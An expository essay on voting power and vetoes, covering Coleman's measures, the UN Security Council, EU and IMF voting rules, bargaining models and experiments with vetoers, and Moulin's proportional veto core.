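The committee has 7 winning coalitions and 25 losing ones, so its power to act is 7/32, or about 22%. Its members have these scores:

| | Winning coalitions in which the member is pivotal | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
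|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | 7 | 7/7 = 1 | 7/25 |
| Members 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/25 |

The word "initiate" is slightly misleading, because a member with a high score can often get a proposal passed that would otherwise fail, but may have no right to make proposals.

Every member's power to prevent is 25/7 times their power to initiate, because ηᵢ cancels out of the ratio. The ratio therefore depends on the rule as a whole and is the same for member 3 as for member 1. A game has as many blocking sets as losing coalitions, so 25/7 is also the number of blocking sets divided by the number of winning coalitions. The power to prevent equals the power to initiate if exactly half of all coalitions win, as under majority rule with an odd number of voters. For this reason, *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) uses Coleman's two measures only for the election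 of the Greek president, where the threshold was 60%.

A vetoer is pivotal in every winning coalition, so a vetoer's power to prevent is always 1 and their power to initiate is A/(1 − A). A stricter rule reduces the vetoer's power to initiate without changing their power to prevent.

A group's score is not the sum of its members' scores. Members 3, 4 and 5 each have a preventing power of 1/7, but together they can stop every proposal. Agreements between members also change the committee's power to act. If members 3, 4 and 5 agree to all vote the way most of them prefer, it falls from 7/32 to 4/32. If instead members 1 and 2 agree to support whatever either of them supports, it rises to 21/32.

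### One number or two?

The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose had already proposed a single measure of voting power in 1946, the probability that a voter is pivotal when all the others vote yes or no at random. It equals ηᵢ/2ⁿ⁻¹ and is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two measures. In the committee, it is 7/16 for members 1 and 2 and 1/16 for the others. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, describe how social choice theorists overlooked Penrose's measure for decades while others, including the American lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965, reinvented it.

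*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) interprets this number with a thought experiment. You will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know the voting rule but nothing about the voters. If you could cast member 1's vote, you would vote yes, which would raise the chance that the proposal passes from 7/32 to 14/32. This would improve your expected result by £437,500, or 7/16 of £1 million, so that is the most you should pay for the vote.

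Someone who would gain £1 million from the proposal's defeat should pay the same price. But this person would then be certain to win, while you would still be more likely to lose than to win. Penrose's measure gives the right price for both buyers, and Coleman's two measures show why their positions differ.

Dividing each voter's score by the total, as the widely used Banzhaf index does, loses still more information. With three voters, each has an index of 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity. But under majority rule, the group's power to act and each voter's powers to prevent and to initiate are all 1/2. Under unanimity, the group's power to act is 1/8, each voter's power to prevent is 1, and each voter's power to initiate is 1/7.

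Coleman was also arguing against the best-known measure of the time, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had published in 1954. They treated a vote as a contest for a fixed prize that the winners divide, and their index estimates each voter's share. Members 1 and 2 of the committee get 45% each, and the others get 3.3% each. Coleman objected that most votes have no spoils to divide. A new law, for example, also applies to those who voted against it. He argued that the usual problem is "controlling the action of the collectivity".

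### The UN Security Council

Under the UN Charter, a resolution on anything other than procedure needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, including those of all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). It therefore needs at least four of the ten elected members as well. There are 210 ways to choose four elected members, 252 ways to choose five, and 210, 120, 45, 10 and 1 ways to choose six, seven, eight, nine and ten, so 848 of the 32,768 possible coalitions are winning.

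A permanent member is pivotal in all 848 winning coalitions. An elected member is pivotal only when exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways. Felsenthal and Machover published these counts in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* (2014), partly to correct an error in Coleman's figure for the Council's power to act. Dividing 848 and 84 by the 31,920 losing coalitions gives the initiating scores.

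The Council had 11 members until 1965, and seven votes were enough. Coleman called that body "nearly immobilized" and found that enlargement had reduced its power to act still further. The table shows both versions of the written rule, and a third that allows for abstention:

| | 11 members | 15 members | 15 members, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act | 2.8% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Permanent member: prevent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
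| Permanent member: initiate | 2.9% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Elected member: prevent | 8.8% | 9.9% | 30.2% |
| Elected member: initiate | 0.25% | 0.26% | 1.3% |

Under the written rule, a permanent member's power to prevent is about 38 times its power to initiate. The ratio is the same for an elected member, though both powers are much smaller. Seven elected members can also block together, because at most eight votes are then left. These groups of seven and the five single permanent members are the Council's smallest blocking sets, but an elected member's power to prevent, 9.9%, does not show this collective veto.

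In practice the Council does not follow the written rule. Since 1946 it has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto, and it later began treating non-participation and absence the same way. A resolution now passes if at least nine members vote yes and no permanent member votes no, so nine elected members can pass one if all five permanent members abstain.

To model this, Felsenthal and Machover give each permanent member three equally likely options (yes, no and abstain) and each elected member two. They admit that the assumption about permanent members is debatable. This gives 248,832 voting patterns, of which 9,949 pass a resolution. An elected member can reverse the result in 3,003 of the passing patterns, which is the 30.2% in the table. For the initiating scores, I count the failed patterns in which a member could make the resolution pass by changing its own vote.

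If no permanent member votes no, each of the 15 members has two options left, and a resolution passes when at least nine of them choose yes. The number 9,949 is the number of ways to choose nine or more members out of 15. So when there is no veto, an elected member matters exactly as much as it would in a Council where any nine members could act. The Council as a whole would be very different under that rule, with a power to act of 30%.

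### The Council of the European Union

Ministers from the 27 member states adopt most EU laws by qualified majority. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* page, last reviewed in February 2026, says that at least 15 states must vote in favour and that they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The one exception is that a blocking minority must include at least four states, so any 24 states can pass a law whatever their population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

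The population figures for 2026 are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025). They give two kinds of blocking set:

- *Four or more states with over 35% of the population.* Germany, France and Italy have 46.84% between them but cannot block alone. They can if Malta joins them, although it has only 0.13%.
- *Any 13 states.* Only 14 are then left to vote in favour. The 13 smallest states can block with less than 10% of the population.

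The five largest states have 66% of the population, so they can pass a law with any ten others. The 24 states other than Germany, France and Italy can also pass one, though they have only 53% of the population. No state has a veto, because the other 26 can always act without it. When a proposal comes from neither the European Commission nor the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, at least 20 states must support it, so any eight can block it.

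The requirement for 15 states would by itself give the Council a power to act of 35%, and the population requirement lowers this further.

Under the Council's first weighted voting rule, from 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Luxembourg's vote could never affect the result. It would matter only if the other states cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

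Of the 64 coalitions, 14 win, so the power to act is 7/32, the same as in the five-member committee. But the power to prevent is spread much more evenly. It is 5/7 for each large state, 3/7 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 0 for Luxembourg. Two bodies can have the same power to act even if one has two vetoers and the other has none.

### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial difficulty. Each of its 191 members has a quota that determines its financial contribution and most of its votes. Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, any change in quotas needs 85% of the total voting power. The United States has 16.49%, according to the Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (2026). All the other members together have 83.51%, so they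 cannot change quotas without the United States.

The United States can block a change in quotas alone, and other members can block one if they together hold more than 15% of the votes. To pass one, the United States needs the support of members with another 68.51% of the votes.

The 85% rule also covers allocating the fund's reserve asset and expelling a member, according to a 2016 IMF list. Other decisions, including suspending a member's voting rights, need only 70%. The United States has no veto over these, since it would need allies with more than 13.51% of the votes to block one.

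According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, amending the Articles requires the consent of three-fifths of the members and 85% of the votes. Any 77 of the 191 members can therefore block an amendment, however few votes they have.

A higher threshold does not necessarily make a vetoer more powerful. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports the economist Dennis Leech's finding that the 85% rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions, and that the power index of the United States falls steeply as the threshold rises. The index falls because a vetoer's score on Penrose's measure is 2A, twice the body's power to act. Once the United States has a veto, raising the threshold cannot increase its power to prevent, but gives other members more opportunities to block what the United States wants.

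A recent dispute also shows how much the measures simplify by treating each member as a single voter. In December 2023 the IMF approved a 50% increase in quotas that would preserve the American veto, but the increase still needed members' formal consent. The journalists Lawder and Shalal reported in 2026 that Congress had not consented, although the current Treasury secretary and his predecessor both supported the increase. In May the Executive Board moved the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*.

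### Are all coalitions equally likely?

Coleman's measures give every coalition the same weight, as if each voter tossed a coin. Real voters have allies, opponents and lasting interests. If members 1 and 2 of the committee always disagreed, nothing would pass. If they always agreed, and the other votes were random, the chance of passing would be 14/32, twice the figure from Coleman's measure.

Max Albert attacked the assumption itself in 2003 because it relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which he considered long discredited. This principle gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the principle leads to contradictions only when there are infinitely many possibilities. For example, if a square's side could be any length up to 2 metres, treating all lengths as equally likely gives a 1/2 chance that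 the side is under 1 metre, but treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4. A vote among n people has only 2ⁿ possible patterns, so this problem does not arise.

That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that ignorance has to be modelled this way. The mathematician Philip Straffin considered a "homogeneity assumption", under which every voter supports a given proposal with the same probability p. If p varies between proposals and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, some proposals attract nearly everyone, and the Security Council's power to act under the written rule rises from 2.6% to 16.5%. An elected member's power to prevent falls from 9.9% to 0.6%, because resolutions that pass usually have votes to spare.

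Felsenthal and Machover object that this assumption makes the voters behave like clones, so it builds in information about them. Even so, the difference is large enough to justify caution about the exact percentages. But a permanent member's preventing score is 100% under both assumptions, and under any other that gives resolutions some chance of passing, because it follows directly from the list of winning coalitions.

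### Judging a constitution

In a debate about the European Union that began in 1999, the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made the more practical objection that measures of this kind are useless for explaining EU decisions because they leave out what governments want and how the institutions work. The Commission writes the proposals, which then go back and forth between it, the Council and the European Parliament. Moberg, a practitioner, added that governments usually negotiate until nearly everyone agrees, so the final vote is often a formality.

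Felsenthal and Machover (2000) were among those who replied, in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*. Defenders of the measures accept that these do not describe the actual influence of particular governments on a known issue. The measures are mainly meant for judging the rules. People who design a constitution may want to give two members equal formal power even if one has better diplomats, just as a legal system gives people equal rights without making them equally successful. To assess the rules alone, one has to ignore what one knows about the members, as if behind a veil of ignorance.

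Coleman had likewise written that his analysis gave no basis for predicting behaviour, although it could be a useful input to predictions. Felsenthal and Machover also use the measures as a benchmark, comparing a member's actual record with its formal power to show how much its alliances and preferences matter. They answer objections about procedure by arguing that the rules of several institutions can be combined into a single larger rule, and that negotiators bargain with the formal vote in mind.

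They go further and recommend the measures as the best available estimate of actual power over the long term, because nobody can predict future issues and alliances. This is harder to accept, since not knowing which states will be allies in 30 years is different from expecting them to vote independently, and Straffin's alternative shows how much can depend on that assumption. The case for using the measures to compare constitutions is stronger, because the two assumptions can lead to different estimates of how often a body will act but the same conclusion about who has a veto.

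## Do vetoers get their way once people bargain?

By Coleman's measures, a permanent member of the Security Council has far more power to prevent action than to initiate it. But *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari 2021) explains that when the UN's founders met in San Francisco in June 1945, delegates from smaller countries feared that members who could block any decision would use this power to impose the decisions they wanted. Coleman's measures cannot show whether vetoers can do this, because they leave out bargaining, in which a vetoer can refuse one offer to get a better one.

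### A favourite that survives but cannot win

When a group chooses from a fixed list of options, a vetoer's favourite is always in the core, because every winning coalition includes the vetoer, who likes no other option better.

But x may still not be the outcome. For example, suppose a three-member committee passes a proposal if member 1 and at least one other member support it, so member 1 is the only vetoer. Member 1 ranks the options a, b, c from best to worst, and members 2 and 3 both rank them b, c, a. The core contains a and b. If the status quo is c, b can pass because all three members prefer it to c, but a cannot because only member 1 does. Once the committee has adopted b, it cannot move to a either, because only member 1 prefers a to b. Member 1 can therefore keep a if it is already the status quo, but cannot get the committee to adopt it.

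With two vetoers who want different things, both favourites are in the core, and at least one of the vetoers must be disappointed.

### Dividing money

The vetoer's position looks much stronger if the three members are dividing £120 and each cares only about their own share. The core then contains only the division in which member 1 gets everything.

Suppose member 2 has £30. Members 1 and 3 can pass a new division that splits this money equally between them. They can do the same with any amount member 2 holds, and members 1 and 2 can do it with any amount member 3 holds. So no division that gives money to member 2 or 3 is in the core. If member 1 has all £120, no other division is better for member 1, so no winning coalition prefers one.

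This argument assumes that members 2 and 3 are willing to take money from each other. Together they are a blocking set, so if they could commit to voting as one and sharing what they got, member 1 would need them as much as they need member 1. Every way of dividing the £120 between member 1 and the pair would then be in the core, because neither side could gain without the other losing.

The core also leaves out how the members arrive at a division. Who makes the proposals and what happens if talks fail both matter a great deal to the outcome.

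### When someone else makes the proposal

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which one person or body, the agenda setter, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Their main example was a school budget, where officials who want to spend as much as possible propose a figure and voters can only approve it or fall back on a status quo fixed by law.

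The same reasoning applies to a single vetoer. Suppose the options are points on a line, the status quo is 2, the vetoer's ideal is 5 and the proposer's ideal is 10. Both prefer points closer to their own ideal. The status quo is 3 away from the vetoer's ideal, so the vetoer will accept anything from 2 to 8. The proposer therefore offers 8, and it passes (assuming the vetoer accepts when indifferent). The vetoer has kept the proposer from getting 10, but has gained nothing over the status quo, because 8 is as far from 5 as 2 is.

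If the two swap roles, the vetoer can propose 5, and the other person accepts because they prefer 5 to 2. The vetoer gets exactly what they want, but only because they made the proposal.

The status quo matters just as much. With the original proposer, the results are:

| Status quo | What the vetoer accepts | Result | Distance from the vetoer's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 3 |
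| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | Only 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 | 2 |

The worse the status quo is for the vetoer, the more the proposer can get, up to 5. Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that a law cutting the school budget to zero if voters reject the proposal may lead to higher spending, even though it seems to protect taxpayers, because voters will approve a large budget to keep the schools open. They gave the same warning about "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before the US Congress that would have made government programmes start from nothing at each review.

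They also suggested a test. An Oregon school district could raise a certain amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending plus 6% a year. If voters could hold out for the budget they wanted, this limit should not affect current spending. If officials control the agenda, districts with a low limit should spend more, other things being equal.

In this model the proposer knows exactly what the vetoer will accept, so vetoes never occur and threats are unnecessary. But American presidents do threaten vetoes, often successfully. Guenther and Kernell, in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, traced the history of every bill passed under such a threat between 1985 and 2016. The threats kept out about half of the provisions they targeted. Similar provisions that presidents had not threatened were dropped much less often. Threats therefore give presidents considerable influence over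 what a bill leaves out, but a president who wants something added still needs Congress to propose it.

### When the committee can keep trying

Negotiations often continue after a proposal fails, which can let vetoers take everything. In *Voting and Vetoing*, Winter (1996) showed that members without a veto earn nothing in any equilibrium of his basic bargaining game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no member can gain by changing only their own strategy.

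The three-member committee shows why. Suppose that each member has an equal chance of making the next proposal, and that the money shrinks to a fraction δ of its previous size whenever the committee rejects one. Let v be the share that member 1 expects before anyone knows who will propose. The other two then expect (1 − v)/2 each. A member accepts any offer at least as good as what they expect from waiting, so there are two cases:

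- Member 1 proposes, with probability 1/3. One of the others will accept δ(1 − v)/2, and member 1 keeps the rest.
- Member 2 or 3 proposes, with probability 2/3. Member 1 will accept δv, and the proposer keeps the rest.

Member 1's expected share is therefore

v = ⅓[1 − δ(1 − v)/2] + ⅔δv,

which gives v = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ).

If a rejected proposal destroys all the money, δ is 0 and member 1 expects a third, like the others. If half the money is lost, member 1 expects 43%, and if only 5% is lost, 84%. As the loss from delay approaches zero, member 1's share approaches 100%. Every agreement has to include member 1 but can leave out either of the others, so members 2 and 3 risk being left out of the next agreement if they turn down a small offer, while member 1 loses only the money destroyed by the delay.

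A deadline also limits the vetoer. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, considered a version in which three members divide 120 points, the points do not shrink, and everyone gets nothing if there is no agreement after 20 rounds. One can solve it by working backwards:

1. In round 20, whoever proposes can take everything, because the others would get nothing anyway. Each member therefore expects 40 points on average.
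2. In round 19, the proposer has to offer a partner 40 and keeps 80. Member 1 is either the proposer or the partner, and so expects 80 × ⅓ + 40 × ⅔, or about 53. The others expect about 33 each, since each of them may be left out.
3. Each earlier round reduces what the other two expect between them by another sixth.

Member 1 expects 81 points with a limit of five rounds and 104 with a limit of ten. With 20 rounds and offers in whole points, member 1 expects 118 and the others expect one each. Winter proposed deadlines to reduce the power of vetoers, but judging by these figures, a deadline probably has to be quite close to make much difference.

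### What vetoers earn in experiments

Drouvelis and colleagues tried this game with 48 students at the University of Nottingham. Each student played ten times for real money, in changing groups and roles. The vetoer earned 69.5 points on average, far more than an equal share of 40 but far less than the predicted 118.

*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) reports a similar experiment in which delay was costly. According to Sung's *Dissertation abstract*, a rejected proposal reduced the money by 5% in some committees and by 50% in others. Drouvelis and colleagues compare their results with those from the 5% committees in an earlier version of this study. The observed shares below are from agreements that gave the third member nothing.

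| | Kagel and colleagues | Drouvelis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoer's share as proposer: predicted | 92% | 98% |
| Vetoer's share as proposer: observed | 62% | 67% |
| Vetoer's share when another member proposes: predicted | 80% | 98% |
| Vetoer's share when another member proposes: observed | 52% | 61% |
| Agreements in the first round | 54% | 51% |
| Average number of rounds | 1.95 | 2.38 |

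In both experiments, the vetoer did well even when someone else proposed, but fell at least about 30 percentage points short of the theory's prediction.

Inexperience explains part of the gap. Over the last four games in Nottingham, the vetoer's average rose to 78.7 points. Players also took longer to agree as the session went on, which suggests vetoers were learning to hold out. In those last four games, vetoers rejected all five of the 40-point offers they received, while the other members accepted 8 of 19. But the vetoer's earnings showed no clear upward trend within these four games, so there is little reason to think a few more games would have raised them to 118.

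Vetoes also slowed the groups down. When any two of the three members could pass a proposal, the Nottingham groups needed only 1.4 rounds on average. Kagel and colleagues likewise found that a vetoer made committees slower and reduced consensus. The veto was especially valuable when the vetoer was also the proposer, and the other members were much more willing to compromise than the vetoer. Sung's abstract recommends limiting vetoers' right to make proposals.

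Another remedy is to let the other members pass proposals without the vetoer. In Nottingham the vetoer had three votes, the two other members had two each, and a proposal needed five. In a separate set of games, Drouvelis and colleagues added a fourth member with one vote and still required five, so the three weaker members could pass a proposal together. They did so in only 12% of games, but the possibility was enough to lower the former vetoer's average from 69.5 points to 52.8 and to raise what the two original weak members earned.

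*Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, by Miller and Vanberg, compared majority rule in the laboratory with unanimity, which gives everyone a veto. Under unanimity, people rejected more offers and lost more money through delay, but they divided the money more equally and everyone received something. A vetoer seems to profit mainly when no one else has a veto, since a proposer who needs everyone's vote cannot turn to another member when one demands too much.

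What members would get if talks broke down also affects them differently with and without a veto. In *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) model players who each receive a fixed payment if talks break down. In their model, a larger payment always helps a player under unanimity, where everyone has a veto, because the others have to offer more to win that player's vote. Under rules that need fewer votes, a larger payment can reduce what the player expects to earn, because the others can choose a partner who will accept less.

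### When an agreement becomes the next status quo

In the models described so far, bargaining ends with the first agreement. But many decisions, such as environmental standards or economic sanctions, stay in force until the same body changes them. Nunnari modelled this by having three members divide a fixed sum in every period. A new division needs the support of the vetoer and one other member, and if a proposal fails, the previous division applies again.

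In the equilibrium that Nunnari describes, the vetoer's share rises over time and never falls. Suppose that the vetoer and member 2 each have half the money, member 3 has nothing, and there is a three-in-four chance that bargaining continues after each period. When the vetoer proposes, they take everything from member 2, give 25% to member 3 and keep 75%. The next time they propose, they take the 25% from member 3, give 12.5% to member 2 and keep 87.5%. Each proposal by the vetoer halves the other two members' combined share.

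Member 3 has nothing at the start but won't accept less than 25%, because they may get to propose later. The vetoer will never accept less than they already have, so the more they have secured, the less a future proposer can take. When bargaining is less likely to continue, the chance to propose later matters less and the vetoer's share grows faster. If there is only an even chance of another period, member 3 will accept 12.5%.

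A vetoer may even give up money to weaken the others. Suppose the vetoer has 50%, member 2 has 40% and member 3 has 10%. The vetoer would accept 45% in a division that leaves one of the others with nothing, because that member will later accept little in return for their vote.

All this requires that the vetoer sometimes make proposals. If only the other two can propose, they offer the vetoer exactly what the vetoer already has, so the vetoer's share never changes. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a veto without the right to propose protects the vetoer's position but does not improve it.

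Nunnari tested the theory on 96 students in San Diego, who divided 60 units worth $2 in each round. The computer chose the first division at random, and a die determined whether each game continued, with a probability of 3/4 in half the sessions and 1/2 in the rest. As predicted, the vetoer's average share rose from round to round, but more slowly where games were likely to last longer. Once a vetoer had at least two thirds of the money, the group reversed this in only 2% or 3% of rounds.

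However, divisions that gave all three members a substantial share often lasted, although the theory predicts that a group will abandon them immediately. When everyone had at least a quarter, everyone still had at least a quarter in the next division 80% of the time in the games likely to last longer and 55% of the time in the others. The experiment could not show whether vetoers eventually take everything, because games averaged only four rounds in one condition and two in the other.

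These divisions may survive not only because of a sense of fairness but also because members 2 and 3 protect each other out of self-interest. If member 2 helps the vetoer take member 3's money, member 3 will then accept little in return for helping the vetoer take member 2's. Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining*, show that sufficiently patient members can sustain this cooperation, and report that their model fits the existing experiments better than earlier ones. The model also implies that a vetoer can sometimes gain by letting the others make more of the proposals, because this can break up their cooperation.

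### More vetoers, less change?

Political scientists have used vetoes to explain why some countries change their laws more easily than others. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, which can be a president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a coalition government. Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as the members of each group become more united.

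The number alone can be misleading. Return to the line with a status quo of 2 and a proposer whose ideal is 10, and add vetoers one at a time:

| Vetoers' ideals | What they all accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 8 | 8 |
| 5 and 3 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 5, 3 and 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 5, 3, 4 and 1 | Only 2 | 2 |

Adding a vetoer never widens the range of acceptable changes. The vetoer at 4 has no effect, because any change that the vetoers at 3 and 5 both accept is also acceptable to anyone between them. The vetoer at 1 prevents all change, and would do so even without the vetoers at 3 and 4.

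The table also shows that vetoers can help each other. The vetoer at 5 has to accept 8 when they are the only vetoer. Adding a second vetoer at 3 changes the result to 4, which is much closer to what the first vetoer wants.

Some of the evidence supports Tsebelis. In a 1999 study of labour law in 15 Western European countries, he found that governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer major laws. But his theory is about how much can change, and vetoers do not always want stability. *Policy Experimentation in Committees* examines a committee that repeatedly chooses between a safe policy and a risky reform. Without vetoers, even a little redistribution among the members lets them try reforms whenever that is best for the group. With vetoers, this takes larger transfers, presumably because the committee cannot outvote a vetoer who expects to lose.

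A more basic difficulty is deciding who has a veto, because constitutions are an unreliable guide. *Veto Power* points out that some European monarchs can refuse to approve laws in principle but not in practice, and that the presidents of European republics can typically only delay a law and ask parliament to reconsider it. Even the American president is not a vetoer in the strict sense, because two thirds of each chamber of Congress can pass a law without the president's consent. To form a blocking set, the president needs the support of more than a third of one chamber.

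It is even harder to tell whether a party in a coalition government has a veto. Suppose three parties each have a third of the seats and two of them govern together. Either can threaten to bring down the government over a bill, but the threat may fail if its partner can pass the bill with the third party. The political scientists Anthony McGann and Michael Latner therefore reject the assumption that coalition partners are veto players. They also dispute the prediction that "consensus democracies", in which several parties usually share power, are slow to change policy.

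## Can blocking power be shared among groups of every size?

A rule could share blocking power by letting each group exclude some of the options and larger groups exclude more. This differs from a veto, which lets one voter stop every proposal while voters without a veto can stop none alone.

A list of winning coalitions cannot describe such a rule. In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, Moulin and the game theorist Bezalel Peleg introduced a more detailed description, the *effectivity function*. For each coalition S, it lists the sets of options B such that S can guarantee an outcome in B, whatever the others do. This is the same as being able to exclude every option outside B, as Keiding and Peleg (2002) point out in *Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium*.

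In *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, Peleg (1998) uses an example from Gibbard. Angelina can marry Edwin, marry a judge or stay single, and nobody has to marry. Angelina alone can force "single", which excludes both marriages. Edwin can exclude only his marriage to her, so the smallest set of outcomes he can force is {single, judge}. Angelina and Edwin together can force "Edwin".

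In the five-member committee, member 1 alone can force only the status quo, while members 1, 2 and 3 together can force any option.

What a coalition can force may depend on who moves first. In another of Peleg's examples, two people each put on a white or a blue shirt. If they choose at the same time, neither can make sure that the shirts match. But if one person sees the other's choice before choosing, that person can make sure they match.

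### Moulin's proportional veto

In 1981 Moulin proposed that a group's power to exclude options should depend only on its size. If there are n voters and m options, a coalition of k voters can exclude

⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Without the −1, all the voters together could exclude everything. Put another way, excluding q options takes more than qn/m voters. With 100 voters, this gives:

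| Number of options | Voters needed to exclude one | Voters needed to exclude all but one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 51 |
| 3 | 34 | 67 |
| 10 | 11 | 91 |
| 101 | 1 | 100 |

With two options, this is majority rule. Smaller groups gain blocking power as the number of options grows, but a single voter can exclude an option only if there are more options than voters.

The last column matches Packel's limit on preventing sets, since a coalition that can exclude all but one option can keep y out just by preferring some x to it. Moulin's formula gives this power to every large enough coalition and part of it to smaller ones.

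Suppose 60 voters rank three options a, b, c from best to worst, and 40 rank them c, b, a. With m = 3 options and n = 100 voters, mk/n is 1.8 for the group of k = 60 and 1.2 for the group of k = 40. Both round up to 2, and subtracting 1 gives the number of options each group can exclude, which is one. The 60 exclude c and the 40 exclude a, which leaves b, although nobody ranks it first. Majority rule would choose a, because 60 of the 100 voters rank it first.

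The result would be the same with 66 voters against 34. With 67 against 33, the larger group could exclude two options and the smaller group could exclude none, so option a would win.

### The proportional veto core

Groups in a real election overlap, and their members agree on some comparisons but not others. Moulin therefore defined a core. A coalition T *blocks* an option c if there is a set B of options such that

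- every member of T prefers every option in B to c, and
- T has enough power to exclude everything outside B.

The *proportional veto core* contains the options that no coalition blocks. In the example, the 40 block a because they all prefer b and c to it and can exclude one option. The 60 block c in the same way, but they cannot block b, because they prefer only a to it and would have to exclude both b and c.

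Moulin proved that this core is never empty. *Computing the Proportional Veto Core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2021) gives a procedure, *veto by consumption*, that always finds an option in it. Voters all eat at the same speed, each starting with the option they like least. When an option is gone, the voters who were eating it move on to the remaining option they like least. The last option to disappear wins.

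Suppose one voter needs 600 minutes to eat a whole option. In the example, the 60 voters finish c after 10 minutes and start on b. The 40 finish a after 15 minutes, when half of b is left. Everyone then eats the rest of b, which lasts until minute 18 and wins.

The winner x is always in the core. Suppose a coalition T of k voters blocked x. Then fewer than mk/n options would be outside B. The members of T eat only x and options they like less, all of which are outside B. But the n voters together eat m options at equal speed, so T eats a total of exactly mk/n options. This is more than the number of options outside B, so T cannot block x.

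Moulin also showed that no rule that treats voters equally can safely give groups more power than this. For example, with 99 voters and three options, a group needs 34 members to exclude an option. If 33 were enough, three groups of 33 could each rank a different option last and together exclude all three.

The members of a blocking coalition must also agree on the same set B. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a version in which each member only has to prefer enough options to c, even if those options differ between members. If one voter ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, the first excludes c and the second excludes a. Under this version, they would together exclude b as well, since each of them prefers something to it, and the core would be empty.

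### Finding the core

Ianovski and Kondratev found a method for finding the core that tests one option at a time. It is much faster than checking every coalition, since 100 voters can form about 10³⁰ of them.

In simplified form, give each voter m/n units of veto power, and let it take one unit to eliminate an option. To test an option c, let the voters use their power only against options they like less than c. Then c is in the core if and only if they can eliminate all the others. In the 60–40 example, each voter has 0.03 units:

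| Option tested | What the 60 can use | What the 40 can use | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.8 units against b and c | Nothing | No, because eliminating b and c takes 2 units |
| b | 1.8 units against c | 1.2 units against a | Yes |
| c | Nothing | 1.2 units against a and b | No, because eliminating a and b takes 2 units |

When an option c fails, the voters cannot use enough power against some set W of other options. Only voters who prefer everything in W to c can use none of their power against W. If there are k of them, the other voters have m(n − k)/n units, which is less than the size of W. Rearranging this inequality shows that the k voters can exclude everything outside W, so they block c.

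Computer scientists call this a maximum-flow problem, like finding how much water a network of pipes can carry, and can solve it quickly. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid fractions by making copies of the voters and options. Doubling both the voters and the options multiplies the bound on the running time by 16. The number of coalitions grows much faster, doubling with each added voter.

The core often contains several options. If all rankings are equally likely and there are many voters but few options, it contains half of the options on average. A group that wants one result therefore needs a way to choose an option from the core.

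### Taking turns to veto

The economist Dennis Mueller proposed such a procedure in 1978, before Moulin defined the core. Each of n people submits a proposal, and the status quo is added as another option, for a total of n + 1. The people then take turns striking out one option each, and the remaining option wins. Moulin extended this to any number of voters and options by giving each voter several veto tokens and making several copies of each option.

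Suppose voter 1 ranks three options a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them b, a, c, and voter 1 strikes first. If both are honest, voter 1 strikes c, voter 2 strikes a, and b wins. But if voter 1 strikes b instead, voter 2 strikes c and a wins, which voter 1 prefers. The procedure is therefore not strategy-proof. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) explains that early voters can strike options they like better because someone else will remove the worst ones later.

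*Sequential Elimination Voting Games* (2022) shows that when voters take turns eliminating options, know each other's preferences and think ahead, the winner is the same as if they had voted honestly in the reverse order. The last voter chooses between two options, so that voter's least favourite can never win, and the others can treat it as already eliminated. The same is then true of the second-to-last voter's least favourite among the remaining options, and so on back to the first voter.

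A voter with q vetoes therefore never gets one of their q worst options. If the order of turns is the same forwards and backwards, as in 1, 2, 2, 1, honest and strategic voting lead to the same winner.

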